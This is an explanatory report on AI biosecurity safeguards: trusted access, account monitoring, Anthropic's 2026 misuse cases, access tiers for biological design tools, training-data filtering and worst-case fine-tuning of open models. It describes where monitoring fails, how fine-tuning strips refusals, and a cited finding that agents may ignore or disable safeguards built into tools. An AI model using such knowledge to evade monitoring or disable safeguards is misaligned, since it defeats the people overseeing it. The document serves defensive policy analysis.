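Scientists without approval still have useful tools. OpenAI offers everyone a free plug-in that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and other research tools. In August Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places on a Claude plan for scientists around the world. The head of a university or nonprofit laboratory can apply and, once Anthropic has verified her, add the rest of her group. Biologists and chemists on the plan still get only Opus models, so the plan makes Claude cheaper for them without loosening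 the restrictions.

The 10,000 places therefore do not show how many scientists have wider access, and there is little other evidence. Anthropic said in August that it had enrolled its first LSVP participants but did not say how many, and in September it referred only to "a set of US organizations". OpenAI has named some of its customers and partners, mostly large companies or well-known institutions. Companies like to announce famous customers, so such a list may make a programme look more exclusive than it is.

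To judge the complaint about small and foreign laboratories, outsiders would need to know how many organisations applied, how many the companies refused, how long each decision took, and how the results differed by the applicant's country and size. The programme announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic include none of these figures. A short list of approved laboratories could mean that the checks are too strict, that reviewers are working through a backlog, or that most small laboratories have not applied.

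## Monitoring accounts and acting on misuse

A scientist who passes an entry check can still misuse a model, and most users never go through such a check. Developers therefore also monitor account activity over days or weeks. This requires stored conversations, but many companies refuse to let an AI provider keep theirs.

### What an account shows that a question does not

Requests that each look harmless can add up to dangerous work. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Someone defending the company might ask either question, but the two together may be signs of an attack.

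Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to find goods, probably for government and defence customers. Anthropic found this hard to detect because the price requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed ordinary. But the buyer had also asked Claude to write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

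An account's history can also show who is using it. Documents a user shares may name an employer, a funder or a laboratory. A sudden change in behaviour may mean someone has stolen the user's login details, and similarities between accounts may show that one group runs them all.

Several weak signs can add up to a reason for concern. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to someone seeking a biological weapon, and that a certain warning sign is 20 times as common in those accounts as in others. An account with that sign has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. If an account shows three independent signs of this strength, the odds rise 8,000-fold (20 × 20 × 20) and the chance is about 7%. That is high enough to have a person review the account, but much too low to treat the user as a criminal.

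In biology the signs are rarely independent. A vaccine researcher may ask about a dangerous virus, animal experiments and high-containment laboratories, all for the same innocent reason, so the real chance would be lower than 7%.

### What follows a flag

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a business customer's stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it. The access goes into a log that the reviewer cannot alter. The reviewer can then dismiss the flag as a false alarm or confirm the misuse.

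When Anthropic confirms misuse, it usually bans the account and any others it can link to the same people. It also uses what it learns to improve its safeguards. For example, after finding people who used Claude to develop software for missiles, drones and other conventional weapons, it introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

Banning a user may not stop their project. Anthropic banned a user who had built a surveillance system for a state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local computers with other models, so the ban did not affect it. A banned user can also take a project to another AI company, which is one reason for developers to warn each other.

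A user who is reported to the authorities can face far more serious consequences than losing an account. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

### The biology cases of September 2026

Anthropic's threat report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published evidence of this kind before. All of the researchers had bypassed controls meant to block access from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

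Three of the cases concerned viruses. One researcher wanted help with a funding application for work that could make a virus more harmful. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Another researcher spent weeks planning research on a virus with pandemic potential. In the third case, the user had Claude draft an application for research on weakening a virus, although the results could also help someone trying to strengthen one. The other two cases concerned the computer-aided design of toxins, in state-supported research with largely medical aims.

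In these cases, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not of Fable or Mythos. The researcher planning the pandemic-virus work exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its classifiers prevented the researcher from using stronger models for this work. It judged that Claude had given limited help, mostly clerical work on data and some ideas for the study's design. Opus 5 gave much more help to the user interested in weakening a virus, drafting the entire application in about an hour.

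Fable's absence from the five cases is only weak evidence that its broad filter works. Anthropic dates four of the cases to May 2026, and Fable 5 did not launch until June.

The classifiers blocked the original requests about the military institute's project. They let most of the toxin work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. They also allowed the application about weakening a virus. Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone are not enough for such technical work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

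Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. For the military institute's project, it also informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator who had supplied the access returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results.

In the toxin cases, Anthropic cites its rule about location as the reason for the bans. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Claude is available would not have broken that rule, so Anthropic would have had to decide whether the biology itself justified a ban.

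Anthropic says it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, although its case studies do name some viruses or virus families. It explains that the people involved are working scientists, that it does not claim they intended harm, and that naming them could endanger them.

Anthropic thinks the cases show that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its access controls, often knowing that their work is dual-use. It does not take the cases as evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

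### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic chose the cases, investigated them and wrote the only public account of them. The company says they are the most notable examples, not typical misuse. The cases also support policies it had already adopted, such as trusted access and storing conversations. None of this makes the account false, but outsiders cannot check whether another investigator would have interpreted the same conversations differently.

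Nobody knows how many cases Anthropic missed. It searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions", but the search could include only activity it had managed to connect to those institutions, and the most careful users would be the hardest to connect. The search found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, but Anthropic did not say how many. McPhillips's news article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, does not distinguish between the two groups and describes all 35 as potentially concerning.

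Experts disagreed about what the five cases meant. For *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz spoke to two experts who had read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the CDC, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

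Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, is more cautious in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). He says it is impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institution's funding and affiliations, and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. He points out that the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

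Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber described the researchers as weapons developers, which Anthropic did not claim. Weber may be right about some of them, but nothing Anthropic has published shows it.

The researchers evaded the access controls, as everyone who uses Claude from a blocked region must, including people who want help with a spreadsheet. Evasion alone is therefore very weak evidence that a user is dangerous, though Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the help that American and European scientists already get.

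Anthropic may therefore have stopped some legitimate research. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the military institute's research into a weapon, but found it concerning that such an institute was doing it. Anthropic erred on the side of caution because missing a real weapons project could do so much harm. That reasoning justifies a ban, which takes away one useful tool, more easily than it would justify publishing a scientist's name. But some of the toxin work was aimed at new painkillers, so even a ban could harm patients.

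Other experts were more concerned about who makes these decisions. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but noted that it had done so voluntarily. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), he said the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, described AI companies in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* as making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

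### The conflict with privacy

Before June 2026, many business customers used Claude under zero data retention, which meant that Anthropic discarded prompts and responses after analysing them. Automated systems could still check each request, but they had no history to search for patterns. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it began keeping all prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days. It then deletes them, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The change did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

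Many firms in regulated industries could not accept this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that strict rules govern who may see some of these firms' material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A firm that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Stored conversations can also interest governments, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule linked safety monitoring with "potential government visibility".

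In a mid-August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the policy "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, but expected it to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors did not adopt similar policies. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for patterns of misuse without keeping customers' data in readable form.

On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention until EFS was ready. The public beta of EFS opened on 23 November, so for nearly 12 weeks some customers could use Fable without the monitoring that Anthropic had recently called essential. Anthropic may have considered these customers low-risk, but the decision shows that it was willing to relax the rule for commercial reasons.

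### What Enterprise Frontier Safeguards shift to the customer

Under EFS, the customer keeps its conversations in its own cloud storage and encrypts them with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen login details. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. As Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. According to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts itself and reports back to Anthropic.

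| Arrangement | Where conversations stay | What automated checks can compare | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Generally nowhere | Nothing beyond the current request | Usually nobody |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Requests over 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| EFS | In the customer's cloud account | Requests over a rolling window | The customer's staff |
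| OpenAI's system, as announced in August | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Related conversations over time | Not OpenAI, which receives only a safety signal |

The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage and has to find people to review the alerts. A large bank already has staff who look for insider threats, and they may recognise a stolen login faster than Anthropic could. They are much less likely to know whether a series of questions about a virus is routine. A drug company would have the right experts, but a reviewer there might have to judge a colleague's work, or a project that senior managers want to continue.

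EFS works best when the customer wants to catch the person responsible. It would be a poor safeguard against an institution that supports the misuse, because the institution would receive the warning and could ignore it. This is a realistic concern, since the September cases included state-supported research. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, so its choice of customers is an important part of the safeguard. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because the safety signal goes to OpenAI, which could investigate or suspend an account without relying on the customer to report itself.

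Anthropic also learns less from misuse. It used its findings from the September cases to improve its safeguards, but Pogorelec reports that the company will not use conversations stored under EFS to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring. If someone finds a new way to misuse Claude there, how much Anthropic learns about it may depend on what the customer tells it.

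## Matching access to risk for biological design tools

Account monitoring works when a company hosts the model and users describe what they want in words. Many biological design tools run on the user's own computer and cannot detect intent or refuse requests, so the main way to control them is to decide who may use them. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard for these tools because it determines whether a developer can enforce any of the others.

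The developers who make this decision are often academics. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that academic laboratories still do most of the development of biological AI models. Rosetta Commons, a consortium with members in more than 100 academic and private laboratories, has hosted RFdiffusion and other well-known protein tools (Rosetta Commons, 2025). A University of Washington institute developed the latest version, RFdiffusion3, and released it as open-source software in December 2025. By contrast, the companies Isomorphic Labs and Nabla give outsiders no access to their newest models, according to Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026).

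Many university groups that build these tools lack the money, staff or expertise to check users, and a group may have nobody whose job is biosecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Many of the rest may not need safeguards, so developers first have to work out which tools do.

### The NTI framework

In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published a framework by Carter and Butchello for making these decisions. It sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes two forms of access. A user can receive the whole model (its code, training data and weights) or use it through an API while the developer keeps it.

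| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
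| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Above level 1, the check for API access is always one step easier than the check for a download. Each step adds to the checks before it:

| Kind of user | What the developer or host checks |
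|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing |
| Identifiable and legitimate | A working email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools, shown by an institutional email address, for example |
| With a reason to use the tool | Identity, through a call or government identification; a place in the scientific community, shown by publications, conferences or an employer's mission; and training on preventing misuse, if a course exists |
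| With a specific project | The project plan, supported by grant documents, the institution's backing or a colleague who knows the work |

Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make DNA to order, which already check their customers. Their checks on high-risk orders are stricter than those at NTI's highest level, and the companies often ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. NTI can justify the difference because a design tool supplies only information, while a DNA company ships physical material. Carter and Butchello say tools connected to laboratory robots may need extra oversight.

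### A gene-therapy model at level 3

NTI's medium-risk example is a model of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies often use to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus, so their bodies may block the treatment. The model designs variants that can evade this immunity. A model that could do this for a dangerous virus would be alarming, but NTI considers this one unlikely to work for other viruses.

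Suppose a doctoral student wants the model to suggest a few variants for her research. If the developers offer an API, she only needs to register with her university email and let them confirm her affiliation. The process could take minutes.

Now suppose she wants to download the model and adapt it to her laboratory's data. The developers should confirm who she is, perhaps by video call, and look for evidence that she is part of the scientific community. Students with no publications could point to a conference they attended or explain their position. She would also have to accept a licence that forbids her from passing the model on.

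If the developers later extended the model to dangerous viruses and tested its designs in the lab, it might move to level 4. The student would then need a reason even to use the API, and a documented project to download the model. People who had downloaded the earlier version would still have it.

The licence is the weakest part of this arrangement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's downloadable models were allegedly used in military applications that their licence prohibited, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. Under NTI's proposal, only approved people could download the weights, and they are easier to hold to a contract than the general public. NTI also suggests asking for a signature instead of a click, or letting users work with the weights on a protected system that prevents copying.

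### Why an API permits easier entry

A developer that gives the wrong person API access can revoke it if it notices the mistake, but it cannot take back a model that person has downloaded, and the person can pass the model on to others.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people download a model, as well as how carefully each person is checked. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 approved scientists download a model and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is about 39%, and one is enough to make the model available to everyone. If the same 500 people used the model through an API, they would have no weights to leak. They could share their passwords, but the developer could cancel those.

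Carter and Butchello describe several ways to monitor use of an API. The host can count each user's queries and look for unusual patterns, ask heavy users for more identification, or flag requests for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. Even a basic check at registration may keep out automated programs, including language models acting on their own.

Easier entry is reasonable only if someone does this monitoring, and Carter and Butchello admit that many of the methods are underdeveloped. A host can easily spot someone who submits 10,000 queries overnight, but will have much more trouble telling whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. A developer who puts a level 3 tool behind an API and never looks at the logs has relaxed the entry check without adding the oversight meant to make up for it, although the developer can still withdraw the tool.

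### How a tool gets its level

A full risk assessment would consider what a tool can do, who might misuse it, what else they would need and how likely they would be to succeed. Few developers have the expertise for that, so NTI offers a shortcut. The developer compares the tool with a list of misuse scenarios for its type, then considers three features that may justify a higher level:

- The developers trained or tested it on new experimental data, especially data about pathogens.
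- It can produce working designs very different from anything in nature.
- It works across a wide range of organisms.

NTI does not say how much weight each feature should get. Its level 2 example works across many forms of life but lacks experimental validation, while its level 3 example is narrow but has a more worrying purpose. Two careful developers could easily put the same tool at different levels. The choice between levels 1 and 2 determines whether the model is available for anyone to download, and the person making that choice may also want to publish the model.

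Carter and Butchello acknowledge that no established method exists for assigning levels. The month after the framework came out, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organisation's next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

More objective measures also have problems. Regulators often treat the computing power used in training as a rough guide to a language model's abilities, as California does in SB 53. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well this works for biological tools. Teran reports that small, specialised models still beat large general ones at some biological tasks, which suggests a threshold based on computing power would miss some of the tools that matter.

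A catalogue can record a model's size and whether its weights are available without establishing what someone could do with it. Direct testing would be better, but *We need more empirical research* finds little published work that measures what biological models enable.

### The Global Risk Index

The most systematic attempt to rank these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in September 2025. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools (1,107 according to Chan and colleagues) through literature searches and suggestions from experts. They shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier and assessed 57 of those in detail.

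RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scored 57 tools on their potential for misuse and on how mature and available they were, then combined the scores. It rated 13 tools, or 23%, "Red", meaning high concern. Another 15 were "Amber", which calls for a closer look at each case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 82.5% of all 57 tools had at least one open component.

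The 23% applies only to a set of advanced tools that the researchers picked to cover different tasks and kinds of misuse, so it is not an estimate for all 1,131 tools. The share of Red tools that are open is also hard to interpret, because availability counted towards the score, which made an open tool more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one.

The researchers found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, a result Chan and colleagues cite. If developers were already matching access to risk, the more dangerous tools would tend to be harder to get.

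The index and the NTI framework use different scales, although NTI recommends the index's scoring guide as a starting point. If Red tools roughly correspond to NTI's upper levels, at least eight tools that NTI would restrict are already open. Nobody can recall them, so the framework can mainly affect unreleased tools.

The ranking will also go out of date quickly, since most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously, with summaries for the public and more detail for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate their own tool's risk, but says the result will not certify that the tool is safe.

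### AlphaFold 3 and CEPI's platform

Some developers already split access in the way NTI recommends. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through a web server, but only people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offered its protein model ESM3 through an API and openly released a smaller version for academic research. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a target.

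AlphaFold 3's terms resemble NTI's level 2, but Google DeepMind reserves the weights for noncommercial users. NTI would let a drug company download a level 2 model because the company has a legitimate interest in it. The noncommercial condition protects Google DeepMind's business but does little for biosecurity. The example shows that scientists will accept different rules for using a model on a server and downloading its weights, but not that such rules keep out dangerous people.

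The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is designing its Pandemic Preparedness Engine around biological risk. The system will use AI agents to combine data and tools for vaccine development, from tracking pathogens to preparing regulatory submissions. Users who want higher-risk data or tools will have to pass stricter checks, according to Carter and Olsen's *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*. CEPI will use the same access tiers to protect patient data and trade secrets, so one set of contracts can serve several purposes. It also plans to use an automated agent to look for signs of misuse.

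Technical development has only just begun, so CEPI has no evidence yet of how well the tiers work. Its plan is also not an independent endorsement of NTI's framework, because Carter helped write both and consults for CEPI.

### Rich institutions, small staffs and reproducible science

Scientists whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that measures of legitimacy favour people at wealthy, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. For example, a researcher at a small clinic that uses a free email service may be unable to provide an institutional email address.

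NTI's answer is to accept different kinds of evidence. An applicant without publications or a well-known employer can give a reasonable explanation instead, and one interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to assess it. This helps honest outsiders, but also dishonest applicants with a plausible story. CEPI faces the same difficulty. It wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, while participants at its March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context. Fixed criteria are easier to apply equally and to challenge. Judgement can accommodate an unusual applicant, but it can also let the reviewer's prejudices affect the decision.

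Carter and Butchello also argue that APIs can make access fairer than open release does. A free download does little for a laboratory without powerful computers or someone who can run the code. A hosted tool with a simple interface could help that laboratory much more, if someone else pays for the computing. NTI therefore asks funders to offer cheap or free hosting to developers who manage access properly.

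Some scientists may object to identifying themselves at all. One interviewee said scientists might fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Another concern was that a platform run by the US government would deter foreign users. NTI has no complete answer to either problem, although CEPI's experience may show whether an international organisation can win more trust.

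Checking users is a more ordinary obstacle. If 1,000 people a year asked to download a level 3 model and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 500 hours, more than a quarter of one person's working year. A university group whose members leave every few years may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. NTI recommends shared platforms that would check users for many developers, and standard licences to reduce legal fees. A platform for an existing research network could also rely on what its members already know about each other.

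Software can do only part of this work. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that implements NTI-style tiers, but for the legitimacy check, the program provides only a place to connect an outside verification service. Someone still has to run that service and decide whom to trust.

Restrictions can also make research harder to reproduce. Other scientists may need the code, data and weights to find errors in a model or build on it, and most journals and many funders require authors to share them. One US national laboratory that Carter and Butchello studied restricted an epidemic model to federal agencies and found few journals willing to publish results from it.

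NTI responds that developers should treat peer review, replication and further development as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. In some cases a developer could restrict the weights but publish the code, which may be enough for others to judge the method. These measures would satisfy a reviewer who wants to check a particular result. They would do less for the many scientists who find errors by trying a model out of curiosity, because at level 4 they would need a specific project before they could download it. This is a loss to science, and it is easiest to justify for the small number of tools at the highest level.

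### When general agents can imitate restricted tools

Managed access assumes that people who are denied a tool cannot get the same abilities elsewhere. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that general AI agents may increasingly be able to use public material to approximate parts of a restricted tool. It said this could weaken controls that depend mainly on limiting access to individual tools or datasets.

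In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt biological AI models from published papers and recovered most of their performance, which suggests that the concern is realistic. The tests do not show how well an agent would rebuild the most dangerous tools, some of which depend on unpublished data. But a developer who restricts a model's weights and publishes everything else can no longer assume that only a skilled team could rebuild it.

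As agents improve, protecting specialised models depends partly on the safeguards on general models. The Forum suggests testing whether agents can reproduce closed tools, and adding authorisation, logging and human review to higher-risk work. It also cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into the tools.

Unpublished experimental data are harder to replace than code, because someone has to repeat the laboratory work. Yassif argues for managing access to the large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years, and thinks that removing existing information from the internet would probably be futile. She leaves open whether it would be enough to control data about human pathogens, or whether controls would have to cover other biological data too.

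## Downloadable models and withheld training data

Controls on data matter most for open-weight models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download, because few other safeguards survive the download.

### Why the other safeguards lapse

People who download a model don't get the developer's classifiers, which are separate programs running on the developer's computers. The developer can vet the first person to download the model but not the people they share it with, and it cannot monitor conversations on someone else's machine. The model's trained refusals are included in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them.

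A release is also permanent. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

The developer may also learn too late that a model was more dangerous than it seemed. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says much of the danger lies in the software that people build around a model. That software can turn a chatbot into an agent, and people can keep improving it for years after the weights are released.

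*Beyond the Binary* reports that developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to take this step, and proposes making a model only as open as its demonstrated safety allows. For biological tools, NTI would base the decision on the tool's risk level.

A developer who releases a model's weights can still limit what the model learns before release. If the model never learned about a dangerous subject, removing its refusals will reveal little about that subject.

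### Leaving biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text and removed documents related to dual-use biology before training the others.

Their filter had two stages, like the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI use on conversations. The first stage searched the training documents for words from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 91% of the training documents contained few or none of these words and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then sort the rest into documents to keep and documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train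 the model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, and many of the removed documents must have been harmless. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage of training, and so removed 5% of the documents there instead of 9.4%.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with WMDP, the public set of stand-in questions that Anthropic also used to test its classifiers. A model could beat chance on these multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models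 did no better than chance on the harder version. They showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models.

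This is probably because safeguards added after training leave the knowledge in the model, whereas a model trained on filtered data has to learn the subject for the first time.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. Nobody yet knows how much hazardous training material an attacker would need.

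Filtering training data seems to work better for removing this kind of knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

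The study's models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, and they answered only test questions. The experiment could not show whether a much larger model would infer the withheld facts from ordinary biology.

### What a filtered model can still do

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

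This matters because many agents can search the web. The researchers reply that a person could find the same dangerous page with the same search tool, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a small model that looks up one fact, but less reassuring for a strong model, which might combine dozens of papers or explain a difficult paper to a beginner.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods work well together. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

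For hosted models, the same weakness could be useful. A developer could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a restricted library only when a vetted scientist is using it. The public would get a model that knew less, and the developer would not need to train a separate one for scientists.

### Viruses missing from Evo 2 and ESM3

The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, also left out hazardous data. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from all the main branches of life, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The model then did poorly at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. ESM3's developers left out viral proteins, and that model did noticeably worse on virus-related tests.

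These results show that a biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes from this that if a company or government trains a model on data that outsiders cannot see, those outsiders will have trouble judging what the model can do.

Excluding data on human viruses also makes models less useful for medicine. According to Chan and colleagues, scientists used protein language models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how the virus would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

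Later fine-tuning restored part of Evo 2's missing ability, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering is not enough by itself.

### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

If fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do, a developer learns too little by testing only the version it plans to release. Before OpenAI published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, it made hostile versions of the larger model and measured what they could do, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

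They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. In that role, they trained the model to stop refusing and then to be as good as possible at biology, with the help of a web browser. They did not release the results.

The exercise was necessary because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the normal version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts.

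The altered model did less well on other tests, and it still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold, on only one of OpenAI's own tests, and by a single point. The two were about equal on average on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach High even after the hostile training.

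OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The halving seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had about the same ability in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers tried to remove the subject almost completely. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a model trained on only 50 of them can still learn it.

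OpenAI also defended the release on the basis of marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored only about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. If an attacker can already download a model that is almost as good, withholding gpt-oss would not prevent much.

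The comparison was, if anything, unfavourable to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same hostile training and so probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

Every developer can use the argument, and small gains add up. If each new open model scores 4 points higher than the best one before it, then after five releases the public can download a model that scores 20 points higher than the original best. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a fixed comparison date of 2023. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and say that developers should also consider a model's absolute risk. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and developers would then need new ways to release models safely.

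### The strongest open models of 2026

Open models were close behind closed ones in biology even before gpt-oss. eWeek reported that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, about 5 points below o3 but well above the expert virologists. That November, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

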